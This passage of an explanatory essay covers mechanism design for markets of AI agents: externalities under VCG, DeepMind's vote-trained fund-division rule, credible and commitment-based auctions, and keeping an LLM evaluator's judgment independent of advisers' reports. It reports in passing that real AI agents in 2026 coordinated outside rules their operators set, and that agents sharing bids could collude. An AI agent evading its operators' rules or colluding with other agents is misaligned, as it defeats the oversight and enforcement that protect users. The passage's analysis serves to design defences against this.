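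The VCG mechanism would prevent the landing if the neighbours took part, because their $12 loss would outweigh the company's $8 gain. But if there are 1,000 neighbours, each loses about a cent, which isn't worth the trouble of sending an agent. The designer would have to estimate the harm and include it in the calculation, as advertising platforms do when they estimate how satisfied readers will be.

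Some of the people a mechanism affects can't take part in it because they arrive later. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines markets where one customer's experience guides the next customer. For example, an agent might ask a caterer about a dietary restriction that the listing doesn't mention. Whether future customers benefit depends on what the platform learns from the purchase and chooses to share. A mechanism that maximizes the value of today's deals gives no weight to those customers.

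### Who chooses the goal?

Mechanism design takes the designer's goal as given. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose an automated search for rules that make self-interested AI systems serve a stated social goal. In their example, a host wants a cake divided equally, so one agent cuts it and the other chooses first. If one guest hadn't eaten all day, this rule would still produce equal pieces, and the search could not reveal that the host had picked the wrong goal.

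Researchers at DeepMind instead let the people affected vote on the rules. Raphael Köster and colleagues did this in 2022 with an investment game. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that needed less data and no existing rules to learn from.

Four people play ten rounds for real money. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10. They can keep their coins or invest them in a common fund, which grows by 60%. The mechanism then divides the fund among the players. The table shows what a player ends up with in one round if the other three invest everything and the poorer players start with 2 coins each.

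| How the mechanism divides the fund | Richer player invests all | Richer player keeps all | Poorer player invests all | Poorer player keeps all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| By coins invested | 16 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 |
| By the share of one's own coins invested | 6.4 | 10 | 6.4 | 2 |

Equal division gives everyone a reason to keep their coins. Dividing in proportion to coins invested gives everyone a reason to invest but preserves the inequality. The third rule rewards poorer players for their effort, but here the richer player would do better to keep their coins. Köster and colleagues found that people preferred the third rule to equal division.

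*HCMD-zero* trained a neural network to divide the fund, as follows:

1. Groups of people played the game twice under the current rule and voted for the game they preferred.
2. Other networks learned to imitate how these people invested and voted, without assuming what they wanted.
3. The rule competed against copies of itself for the votes of the imitated players and changed to win more of them.
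4. New groups played under the improved rule, and the process repeated.

After seven repetitions, new players tried both the trained rule and the third rule in the table, then voted on which to use for a final game. The trained rule won 54.3% of the votes, a small lead that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). The two rules did about equally well on investment and inequality. The trained rule resembled the one from Köster and colleagues' experiment, although its training used 1,242 games instead of 4,809. It returned almost nothing to anyone who invested less than a certain share of their coins.

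The votes replaced the designer's judgment about how to trade off wealth against equality, but the designer still chose the game, the voters and the voting rule. Balaguer and colleagues warn that a majority could use such a system to dominate a minority. In their game, the three poorer players can outvote the richer one. The richer player's main protection is the option not to invest, and people without such an option would have less protection.

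They also mention strategic voting. With only two rules to choose from, voters lose nothing by voting honestly if the vote decides nothing else. But if the votes also train the next version of the rule, voters may gain by voting for something they don't want, like the raters who misled a model's training. The method also exposes people to unfinished rules while it learns, which is acceptable in a game with small stakes but could harm people in a real institution.

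### An operator that cheats

Strategy-proofness gives agents a reason to be honest but gives the operator none. Vickrey worried about fake bids, for example. If Ana's agent bids $10 and the next bid is $8, the operator can invent a bid of $9.99 and charge her that amount. Her agent sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell the bid was fake.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism *credible* if the operator can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would detect. They studied auctions that maximize the seller's revenue, in which only winners pay and bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Among sealed-bid auctions of this kind, only the first-price auction is credible. The winner pays their own bid, so they would notice an overcharge. Among strategy-proof auctions of this kind, only the ascending auction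 is credible.

To see why the ascending auction is credible, suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $12, so the operator's best minimum price is $6. Ben's agent leaves at $8, and only Ana's remains. The operator could sell to her for $8 or pretend that someone else is still bidding, but it knows only that her value is between $8 and $12. If it pushes the price to $9, there is a one in four chance that she leaves and the slot goes unsold, so it earns ¾ × $9 = $6.75 on average, less than the $8 from an honest sale. An honest sale also earns more on average at any other price above the minimum.

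An operator therefore can't run a single-round, sealed-bid auction that is revenue-maximizing, strategy-proof and credible. It has to choose between a first-price auction, in which bidders must guess what others will bid, and an ascending auction, which takes many steps.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) proposes a two-round auction to deter the operator from cheating with fake bids. In the first round, each agent submits a locked bid that nobody can read or change. In the second, the agents unlock their bids. The operator can still plant fake bids, but it has to lock them before seeing the real ones. There must also be a penalty for bids that stay locked, or the operator could plant many and unlock only the most useful. The original design needed a blockchain. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports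 that later work replaced the blockchain with any channel on which everyone sees the same messages.

Bidders could also catch the operator by telling each other their bids. If Ben's agent told Ana's that it had bid $8, and Carla's agent told Ana's that it had bid $5, the false $9.99 would be obvious. But agents that can share their bids can also use that information to collude.

### An operator that reads

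A language model can run a mechanism in which participants submit written advice instead of numbers. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers a company that wants to move a software system to new machines. Several providers submit plans, forecasts and claims about their skills. The company could ask one model to read these, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and decide the payment. A provider could then write its plan so that the model later judges the work more favorably, for example by describing a day of downtime as a normal part of a successful move.

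Under Della Penna's principle, a report may influence the decision but not the evaluation that sets its author's pay. The company can use every report to choose a provider, but it should then evaluate the work with evidence from other sources, such as hidden tests, records of what the software did or a later audit.

The separation will rarely be perfect, so Della Penna calculates how much influence a mechanism can tolerate. Let ε be the most that an adviser's own report can change the probability of any set of evaluations, and L the largest difference that the evaluation can make to its pay. If honesty would earn the adviser γ more than lying under a perfectly separate evaluation, the imperfect one reduces this advantage by at most 2Lε. Half of that comes from influencing one's own evaluation and half from telling a biased evaluator what it favors. If the adviser could also gain up to D by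 swaying the decision, it will be honest as long as

γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose L is $100, γ is $35 and D is $20. If ε is 5%, the right-hand side is $30 and the adviser is honest. If ε is 20%, it is $60 and honesty is no longer guaranteed. Doubling the payments doesn't help, because γ rises to $70 but the right-hand side rises to $100. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it also makes influence over the evaluation more valuable. The company could instead use an independent evaluation in a random three quarters of cases, which would reduce ε from 20% to 5% and restore the guarantee at the original payments.

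Separate calls to the same model may not keep the evaluation independent of the report. Della Penna cites evidence that language models favor text they recognise as their own, so a provider that used the evaluator's model to write its report could have an advantage. The theory shows how small ε must be, but someone still has to measure ε in real systems. The theory also leaves other problems open, including collusion and advisers who enter under several names.

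### Rules that someone enforces

In 2026, real AI agents coordinated outside the rules their operators had set, so a mechanism also needs enforcement. An auction's guarantees fail if agents can pay each other secretly, and a contract is ineffective if nobody can collect the penalty for breaking it. The operator must therefore be able to trace each agent to a user, see relevant messages and payments, and cancel deals that break the rules.

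Some of the necessary tools exist. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that let agents reach a service, pay for it, and prove their identity and past behavior. None of them determines who gets a resource when many agents want it. An operator could use the identity and payment protocols to exclude agents that cheat, but it would have to supply its own allocation rule. Users would still need a way to check that the operator follows that rule.
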